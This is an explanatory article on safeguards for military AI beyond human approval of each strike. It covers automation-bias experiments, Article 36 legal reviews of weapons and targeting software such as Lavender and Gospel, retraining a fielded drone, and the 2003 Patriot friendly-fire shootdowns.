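# Safeguards for military AI beyond human-in-the-loop control

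## Human control of military AI and the safeguards beside it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once took human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone video, ranking targets or steering an aircraft. Debate about it centres on the use of force, and often on a single safeguard, the rule that a person must approve each attack. There are other safeguards too. Lawyers review new weapons, engineers test them, designers limit where and for how long they can operate, officials approve or refuse them, and states try to check on one another. Most of this work happens before anyone has to decide whether to approve an attack, which makes it important when the person deciding has little time or information.

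### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It detects and tracks an incoming projectile and can fire hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at it without human input. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but leaves the decision to a person. One example is Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend targets to human analysts.

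The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the wording favoured by the US defense department and many other bodies covers missile interceptors and even landmines. Narrower definitions have been politically useful. Britain's defence ministry, for example, once reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any.

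The distinction between the two categories matters because many rules cover only weapons. The US directive on autonomy in weapons excludes other systems, so in DiNapoli's reading, no published US rules would specifically cover a target recommender like the Gospel. Yet a wrong entry on a list of recommended targets can lead to the same deaths as a fault in a weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

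"The loop" is a cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no person involved at that stage. C-RAM can run in any of the three modes, so the terms describe how a system is used rather than what type of machine it is.

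DiNapoli would drop the "loop" vocabulary for four reasons. First, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of managing its speed. Second, the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes. A person can be in the loop by pressing "fire" whenever a red light comes on or by studying the target for an hour, and officials who promise a human in the loop rarely specify which kind of involvement they mean. Third, the vocabulary draws attention away from the people who design and test a system. Fourth, it defines the human's position by reference to the machine, when the machine ought to be subordinate to human command.

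### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, has three basic rules for attacks, whatever the weapon:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
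- **Precautions.** They must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which include checking the target, choosing weapons and timing with care, and calling off an attack when the facts change.

These duties bind states and people. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, states expressly that the law imposes no obligations on machines. Proportionality is the hardest rule to hand over to a machine, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. Human approval is meant to supply that judgement, and Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, described an expectation that the human at the end of the chain makes the last assessment.

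### Where approval falls short

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Speed is the plainest difficulty. A C-RAM operator has only a few seconds to respond to a mortar round, and a former operator quoted by DiNapoli thought the job was close to "the limits of what humans can react to". Speed also weakens on-the-loop supervision. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, argues that short decision windows and machine speed turn nominal supervisors into rubber stamps.

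AI can greatly increase the number of strikes, a problem that would remain even if humans approved each one carefully. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives the example of human analysts who might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find fifty in a day. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back because they could not find or strike them all. AI removes that limit. Each strike may pass the proportionality test while the total destruction far exceeds what was possible in earlier wars, and an officer who judges one target at a time doesn't weigh the total. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as a finding. Among other remedies, he suggests a presumption that AI-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, though he concedes that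 such a rule could tempt defenders to hide among civilians.

Staffing figures suggest that the change of scale is real. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid, matched the performance of a cell that needed more than two thousand support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

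Human approval also depends on a working connection. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and radio barely reaches a submerged vehicle. Once the link fails, nobody can approve the machine's actions, and it turns back, shuts down or carries on alone, depending on what its developers chose during design and testing.

A human approver can also lack information that matters to the decision. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes AI sorting that discards options before a commander sees them, so that the commander chooses sensibly from a list that is already wrong. Many AI models are also opaque, and even their developers cannot fully trace how an input led to an output. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who asks such a system for ten priority targets. Wording the request carefully gives her only the illusion of control if even the developers do not understand how the system arrives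 at its list.

To explain what went wrong with Lavender, Israel's system for generating lists of suspected combatants, Kahn and colleagues point to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept from it. They think early reports that operators decided on strikes within seconds were probably incorrect. If they are right, the most important decision was the commanders' choice of that confidence level, made before any operator saw a name.

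### Automation bias and the evidence for it

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The standard military example is from 2003, when US Patriot missile crews relied on their system's automation. The bias may get worse as machines improve. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

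People also sometimes reject good advice from automated systems, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode the system.

Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively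 tested or still in testing. They counted automation bias only when a participant changed an answer to follow wrong AI advice in one of the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough detail to classify the aircraft.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it at a predicted rate of 8.3%, against 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. (The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.) Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. It may, but the experiment did not test training. The cadets were also far better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing on a two-way choice. People who are guessing have good reason to rely on an adviser. The statistical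 adjustment accounts for some of this difference in skill, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public's answers also date from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion the much more common fault. But that figure seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who rightly kept a correct answer would count as averse. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which would be roughly 520 of these. The 45% figure is based on 516 rounds, or nearly all of those with advice.

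Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. Good operators appear to use evidence from testing to decide how far to trust a machine, so a careless or outdated test report could mislead them.

A larger study points away from automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), their two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, but more detailed information closed that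 gap. The experiments measured willingness to strike, not whether the strikes were right, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce exhaustion, fear or a commander impatient for the next target, the conditions in which critics expect rubber-stamping. On present evidence, automation bias is a real risk whose size depends on the people, the stakes and the interface, and nobody has measured it in combat.

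### The case for strengthening human control

Many advocates of human control accept most of these complaints but conclude that human control should be strengthened. They argue that if approval has become hasty or ill-informed, armed forces should give people more time and better information, and should not use systems that make this impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

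DiNapoli also wants more human control, but defines it more loosely, as people's ability to understand and shape what a system does. They can exercise it as designers, testers, operators, or supervisors, and less control at one point calls for more at another. On this view, a thoroughly tested C-RAM remains under human control even in automatic mode, because engineers decided in advance what counts as a threat. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon picks its target.

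Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since DiNapoli counts testing as part of "control" and others would list it as a separate safeguard. The substantive disagreement is about cases where nobody can intervene. Training and clearer displays may well improve an operator's judgement, but they do not help when a mortar round leaves too little time to act or the communications link is jammed. In those cases, a state must either forgo the weapon or rely on work that people did earlier. Governments have left themselves room to do the latter. The chair of the Geneva experts told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the experts had agreed by consensus in September 2026 on a text requiring control and human judgment. Turkey said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that it does not read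 those words as requiring constant direct control.

### Safeguards over the life of a system

DiNapoli recounts a 2017 collision that shows what can go wrong when attention stays on the operator. The destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody who had developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences. No AI was involved, but an AI targeting system is also developed and introduced before an operator uses it, and each stage offers a chance to catch a fault.

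| Stage | Main safeguards | What they are meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Early legal review; built-in limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements | A weapon that nobody could use lawfully, or one that strays beyond its task |
| Purchase | Contract terms on safety, transparency and testing | Dependence on a product that the buyer cannot examine |
| Testing | Verification and validation; realistic trials | Faults that would otherwise first appear in combat |
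| Fielding | Completed legal review; official approval for stated conditions | Use that runs ahead of the evidence |
| Use | Supervision; means of deactivation; monitoring and investigation of incidents | Repetition of errors that testing missed |
| Update | Fresh tests and a fresh legal review | Old approvals covering a system that has changed |

Legal review is a state's own assessment of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. It appears at several stages because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires it from a weapon's study through to its adoption. States can also apply safeguards when they buy weapons, a stage that is easy to overlook. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, regard defence contracts as a form of soft law because a ministry can, without a treaty, refuse to buy what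 a company will not explain or submit to trials. For software, updates cause the most trouble. The 2025 Geneva draft calls for a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that kept learning in the field, and might alter its own program, almost certainly could not undergo the testing it would need.

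In engineering, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. Suppose a contract calls for software that recognises 95% of tanks in a set of desert photographs. Software that recognises 96% passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the army plans to use it in snowy forest, against tanks under camouflage nets. Test and evaluation is the wider work of gathering evidence about a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria.

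Treaty verification, unlike engineering verification, means checking whether another state keeps an agreement, and it would apply mainly once systems are in the field. An engineer verifying a weapon normally has the code, the test records and the cooperation of the people who built it. A foreign inspector has only what the inspected state chooses or has promised to show, and that state may have good military reasons to show little. Software is also harder to inspect than missiles and launchers, which stay the same between visits. Two drones that look identical may run different software, one version waiting for a person's approval and the other not, and a technician could swap the versions after the inspector leaves.

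## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires states to review their own new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by other international law that binds the state. The aim is to keep weapons that nobody could use lawfully off the battlefield, and to put conditions on those that would be unlawful only in some settings. The drafters did not define the key terms, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes considerable disagreement among states and scholars over their meaning.

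### The steps of a review

The treaty does not specify who conducts a review. Some states have reportedly set up standing committees, but a single defence-ministry official can conduct a review, and in principle so can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Reviewers need enough law to judge the weapon and enough engineering to understand the evidence about it, such as test results, computer models and technical specifications. Buchan doubts that a commander at the front could manage this for a complex AI system, since the experts who understand it are elsewhere, often working for the manufacturer. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that companies may hold much of the performance data a reviewer needs, and that contracts and trade secrets can make it hard to share.

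Reviewers then decide whether the item comes under Article 36 as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A weapon is an instrument for attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. In practice, states extend the term to the whole weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a reviewer of a missile must also consider its built-in targeting sensor. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by drone swarm, rather than the tactics a unit chooses for a particular operation.

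Article 36 applies to more than newly invented weapons. A Belgian officer explained on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that Belgium's forces review every weapon not yet in their arsenal, as well as older weapons if a modification has changed their function. A state that buys a weapon must review it even if the seller's government has already done so, because the seller may have exaggerated its accuracy and the buyer may plan to use it differently.

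The duty to review a new weapon begins while researchers are only exploring an idea, when a light review is enough. A more thorough review follows during development, and another comes before the weapon enters service. This last review can be brief if the earlier ones went well.

Reviewers first check whether a specific rule bans or restricts the type of weapon under review, as a treaty does for chemical weapons. If they find none, they apply general rules, above all the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. They also consider human rights law and environmental law where these bind the state. For example, an AI system for mass surveillance may interfere with civilians' right to privacy.

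Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to fit into a review, because compliance usually depends on facts that only the commander has at the time. Buchan describes a soldier firing into dense woodland. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she has only heard a rustle, but probably not if intelligence reports have warned her of an ambush from those trees. A lawyer reviewing her rifle can leave that judgement to her. An AI system that picks or proposes targets takes over part of that judgement, and Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviewers must check such systems against targeting law as well.

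Lawyers also disagree about the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. According to the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024), reviewers must apply these standards to any weapon that no specific agreement covers. The standards could weigh heavily against machines that choose human targets. Buchan thinks that in practice states use the clause only as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate test. The United States said in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

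The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Conditional approval is likely to be common for AI. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. For such cases, Australia's published guide to legal review includes the finding that use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". These limits help define the weapon's operating envelope, which is the set of places, targets, durations and conditions for which people have tested and approved it.

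Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. Soldiers can therefore commit a war crime with a weapon that has properly passed its review.

### How many states conduct reviews

Most states appear not to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. The usually quoted figure of fewer than 20 states that do comes from *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), an article on the Australian policy site The Strategist, and Buchan still repeats it in 2026. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, published somewhat later than the article, counts "at least twenty". It starts with nine countries that the ICRC listed in 2006 (Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) and adds four where Jevglevskaja interviewed review officials (Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland). It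 also includes Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Mexico and Russia, which had told other governments that they follow Article 36, and Israel, which had publicly described its own approach.

The rise from nine to twenty states known to conduct reviews probably reflects better searching as much as better compliance. A government's assurance at a diplomatic meeting is also weaker evidence than an interview with the officials who conduct the reviews, although Denmark has published its regulation. Two of the twenty, Israel and the United States, have not joined the protocol, so 18 of its 174 parties, about one in ten, are known to do what it requires. Others may rely on their allies' reviews, but under the ICRC's guide these are not a substitute for their own.

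Cost may be part of the explanation. According to the article in The Strategist, evidence on a weapon's performance and its effects on health and the environment can be expensive to gather, and the expense rises as weapons become more complex.

### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

Jevglevskaja counted 22 states that were not parties to the protocol, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Article 36 can bind them only if it has also become customary law, which forms when states widely follow a practice and accept it as legally required.

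The case that Article 36 reflects customary law looks weak, though Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think it arguable. Supporters can point to the protocol's very wide membership and to an earlier treaty, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which also contained a duty of review. But few members are known to comply, and those that do may only be meeting their treaty obligations. The conduct of non-members is better evidence, and the only two known to review weapons avoid calling it a duty under Article 36. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and has told other governments that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, without calling the article customary.

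The ICRC instead infers a duty to review new weapons from Article 1, common to all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and to ensure respect for it. Buchan partly agrees, since a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields weapons without checking them. But that duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would apply only before fielding and require states to consider only IHL.

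The United States has reviewed new weapons since 1974, before Additional Protocol I existed, so it would probably continue whether or not customary law required it to. The dispute over custom does affect what it reviews, because a state that conducts reviews as a matter of policy can choose their scope. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general.

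### How AI weakens the evidence

A legal review is only as good as the evidence about how the weapon behaves. Buchan identifies four difficulties that AI creates for reviewers.

Many AI models are opaque. A weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very accurately in trials, but if nobody can explain how, its success may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement". Suppose that all the combatants in a trial wore helmets and none of the civilians did. A model that had learned only to detect helmets would get a perfect score, but might later fire on a rescue worker wearing one. The reviewer could not determine from the score alone which feature the model had used.

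Training data can be incomplete, synthetic or biased, and a system trained on it may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Testing may fail to reveal this if engineers take their test pictures from the same collection as their training pictures, because both sets will have the same gaps. For example, if the collection has no pictures of refugees on tractors, a weapon can score highly even though it was never trained or tested to recognise them.

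Some systems continue to learn in service, so their behaviour in an attack may differ from the behaviour tested for the legal review. More testing beforehand doesn't solve this, because the systems change in response to what they encounter later.

Enemies might also break into a system and reprogram it, or alter an object's appearance so that the system misidentifies it. Buchan gives the example of a school bus disguised so that a weapon mistakes it for a military transport. Ordinary accuracy tests measure how often a system fails on inputs nobody has tampered with. An attacker searches for the rare inputs that make it fail, so a failure rate of one in ten thousand on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

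Technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, Buchan expects the reviewer to restrict the system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system. Constant human control may be the easiest condition to write down, but it brings back the problems of human approval, such as haste and poor information. A reviewer who relies on it needs evidence about the operators as well as the machine.

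Some critics think the law that reviewers apply is also inadequate. An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its strike, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. For that reason, ICRC (2026) urges states to adopt new binding prohibitions and restrictions. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argues in *Autonomous weapon systems* that national reviews will not be enough without a separate legal duty to ensure human control. Such a duty would give reviewers a specific rule on control to apply.

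### Whether targeting software needs a review

Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, is an easy case. It detects an incoming missile or mortar round, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, works out when it can intercept safely given the danger from falling debris, decides to fire and adjusts the interceptor in flight. Buchan treats all this as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from detection to interception.

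Israel's Lavender system marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, and Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other staff plan the strikes. Israel has often paired Lavender with a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. It is hard to call any of the three a weapon because people make the decisions between the software's output and the explosion, so the dispute is over whether they are means of warfare.

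Buchan says the AI systems that help Israeli operators find enemy forces and structures need a legal review, even though people make the final decision, because they directly affect Israel's capacity to attack. On this view, any surveillance system that collects and processes information for targeting needs a review, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not.

Support for the narrower view comes more from state practice than from argument. The United States limits its reviews to weapons and weapon systems, and it has defined a weapon system restrictively. A 1979 Army regulation counted only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would exclude a list of names. Lawyers also once commonly treated "means" as a synonym for "weapons". The broad view is also difficult to limit, since a terrain map might be exempt until an officer uses it to choose an aim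 point, which makes it part of the targeting process.

Goussac and Liivoja consider debate over these categories too legalistic. They propose that states instead ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. Under this approach, a surveillance drone might need a review under the law of the sea or human rights law even if it could never hurt anyone.

The broad view seems stronger for software that generates targets. Article 36 exists to find unlawful uses before they happen, and errors in such software can be as deadly as faults in a weapon. But a review would not necessarily have changed much in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey, who are highly critical of how Israel has used AI there, think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. They think the main problem was how the military used the systems, at a volume and speed that made it harder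 to comply with the law.

A reviewer could address some of that by attaching conditions to approval. Where's Daddy? is meant to enable strikes on people in their homes, often in built-up areas, and some of those people may be low-ranking. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders of the danger of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before every attack. The reviewer should also tell them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition. For a system like Lavender, a reviewer could set the lowest confidence score on which analysts may act. This would bring legal scrutiny to the choice of threshold, which Kahn and colleagues consider decisive. Such conditions work only if commanders put them into orders and people follow them. Israel is not a party to the protocol, so Article 36 did not require it to set any.

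### One review or many

Australia's defence department commits in its 2024 guide to reviewing autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. Buchan rejects the view that review should continue throughout a system's life, and cites as examples of it the guide and *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022). The two sources are not entirely independent, since Copeland, as an Australian colonel, chaired an expert meeting on the subject that Australia's military convened in 2024.

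Assaad and Dorsey give two reasons for repeated review. Machine-learning models can change after deployment, so a single check beforehand may no longer be enough. People also find new uses for a system. The American military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators experimented with it until they were using it for targeting. Lawyers who wait for engineers to report software modifications might miss that kind of change.

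Buchan relies on the word "new". An existing weapon becomes new only when someone changes it materially, and whether a change is material depends on the facts. If a military has software that passively defends its networks and modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, it must review the software again. It doesn't need a new review if engineers only make an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan would also require a fresh review when a state's legal obligations change, as they could if governments agreed new rules on autonomous weapons.

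The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule requires staff to obtain a legal review of any new or "materially modified" weapon before it enters service, which is much like Buchan's test. In a statement Buchan quotes, Britain's defence ministry promises another review after any change in a system's use or capability. A British reviewer would therefore have had grounds to review Maven again.

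### A drone retrained after fielding

Retraining shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a material change. Suppose an army fields an armed drone that finds and attacks tanks without human approval. Lawyers approved it for open country after tests in which it recognised 95% of tanks and mistook one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank. The enemy then covers its tanks with tyres, and the drone starts failing to recognise them. Engineers retrain the recognition model overnight on pictures of the disguised tanks, while the aircraft, warhead and orders stay the same.

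The numbers are invented, but lawyers and engineers discussed the tyre trick at a symposium in May 2025. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army lawyers, describe the session in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They explain that under Army rules, a modification invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

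The drone's intended use is still to attack tanks, but its effects may have changed. Suppose the retrained model recognises 90 disguised tanks in 100 but has also learned to associate tyres with tanks. It now mistakes five civilian vehicles in 1,000 for tanks, many of them farm trucks loaded with tyres. If the drones observe 2,000 civilian vehicles in a week, the expected number of mistakes rises from two to ten. That would be a material change on any sensible reading, including Buchan's. Yet nobody could have predicted it without testing the model if the update was described only as retraining on new pictures of tanks.

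A rule that requires legal review only after a material change depends on testing after every change, to find out which changes are material. In a workable version, engineers would run a fixed set of tests each time they retrain the model, and lawyers would decide in advance which results require a new review. The tests must cover the old conditions as well as the new ones, because retraining can make the model worse at tasks it used to do well. Under Australia's approach, a reviewer would also follow the weapon throughout its service, but would still need these test results to review it usefully.

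Other updates are easier to classify. If retraining improved recognition of undisguised tanks and caused no new errors, Buchan's test would not require another review. Training the drone to attack pickup trucks would require a new review on almost any reading, because civilians also drive them.

McKee and Colclough think that armies will sometimes need such updates within hours, which makes review harder. Until the test results arrive, this army can keep flying the approved version, which misses disguised tanks but endangers no additional civilians. Soldiers may still die because of the delay, so commanders will press for exceptions. If the drone retrained itself in flight, the army would have no approved version to fall back on and no time to test the new one. The drone could change even between frequent reviews, so lawyers could approve such a weapon only if its designers had fixed narrow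 limits on what it could change.

### Secret reviews by interested parties

States usually conduct reviews in secret and often classify the results, because a list of conditions in which a weapon performs badly would help an enemy. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a state reviews its weapons rigorously or at all. Buchan reports that this secrecy has led to inconsistent reviews and to scepticism about them.

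Governments have responded by sharing their procedures. Fourteen states compared their practices at a British forum in 2015, according to the UK government (2016). Australia has convened a series of expert meetings on autonomous weapons since 2023. Experts from eight states attended the second, according to *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented how their countries conduct reviews (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and jointly define best practices. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state builds confidence by being open about how it reviews weapons, even when it cannot reveal the results.

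Published review procedures answer only part of the criticism. They show that a state has a process and give other states something to copy, but they don't show how carefully officials applied it to a particular drone or how many weapons they refused. States that attend voluntary meetings on legal review are also likely to be the ones that already take it seriously.

The second criticism is that states judge their own weapons. During negotiations on the protocol in the 1970s, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but it did not win wide support, and states adopted a duty of national review instead. India has been sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, while China and Brazil have doubted their value for autonomous weapons. At a 2016 meeting, some delegations saw limited value in national reviews without common international standards. Drawing on other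 fields of regulation, the campaign group Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic have suggested making some results or processes public and involving independent bodies in enforcement. The group's paper *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* also recommends clear political accountability for the outcome and further review whenever new evidence of harm emerges.

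Defenders of national review can reply that states have their own reasons to review weapons honestly. Using an unlawful weapon can make a state responsible for breaches of IHL and expose its soldiers to prosecution. Britain's defence ministry presents its reviews partly as an assurance to commanders, soldiers and allies. Every buyer must also conduct its own review, so lawyers in several countries may examine a widely exported weapon even if one government is lenient. This safeguard is weak if only about twenty states have reviewers, and it doesn't cover weapons that a state builds for its own use.

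Self-interest gives an army more reason to reject a weapon that endangers its own troops or embarrasses it before its allies than one that works well but harms civilians in ways that are difficult to trace. A later article in The Strategist criticised the Australian government for appearing to treat Article 36 reviews as enough to ensure compliance with IHL. Australia is among the most open states on the subject, so the criticism would apply more strongly to most others.

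### Proposals for faster reviews

Reviewers are under pressure to speed up, largely because of the war in Ukraine, where both sides alter drones and software within days. McKee and Colclough think that the US Army's system, in which one legal office in the headquarters handles reviews, cannot keep up. They suggest three changes:

- Lawyers attached to units would write preliminary reviews, and senior lawyers would give final approval as the weapon matured.
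- Headquarters would review a base system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications to it.
- A streamlined board would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, using AI to screen them.

Delegating the decision to the theatre's lawyers would suit the retrained drone, because they would know about the tyres and could act quickly. But in Buchan's view, they may lack the technical knowledge and breadth of legal knowledge needed to review an AI system. They would need at least the test results and some engineers to explain them. With AI screening, a human reviewer might not see an update that the model wrongly ranked as minor.

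Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that legal review should run alongside a weapon's development. They point out that testing a model can take longer than building the next version, and that even small changes to its training data can alter its behaviour significantly. A review that begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy is out of date by the time it ends, and if it finds a defect, engineers must rework every version they have since built on the faulty one. Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to comment on designs as they develop. The same evidence could then serve the legal review, the testing and the separate policy approval that the United States requires for autonomous weapons.

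The idea would also help with the problem Goussac and Liivoja describe, that evidence held by companies is hard to obtain. But companies could decline the advice, including those that need it most. Advisers who had spent two years helping to develop a weapon might also find it hard to recommend rejecting it, which is a reason to have someone else sign the final review. Assaad and Dorsey would instead put pressure on companies by having states refuse to buy a system until its maker has demonstrated that it complies with the law.

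## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what testing missed

In March and April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system for intercepting aircraft and missiles. The Army had fielded it in 1984 and tested it many times since. Soldiers supervised it in action. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion improving it since the 1991 Gulf War, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Legal reviewers and the officials who approve weapons rely on test results, so they need to know why years of testing did not prevent the shootdowns.

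A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the airspace on a screen. Software uses the flight path and other features of each object the radar tracks to classify it as a type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In 2003 the software applied fixed criteria that programmers had written, so it was not a learning system. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

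Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He thought Safeguard's logic unsuitable for the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot defends, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. They did use it in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles that came too fast for people to handle each step. In Hawley's account, apparent success then made the Army complacent. (Government auditors later found strong evidence for only about 9% of the reported intercepts, as Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, notes.)

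### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit RAF Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair of aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew's screen had shown it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at them.

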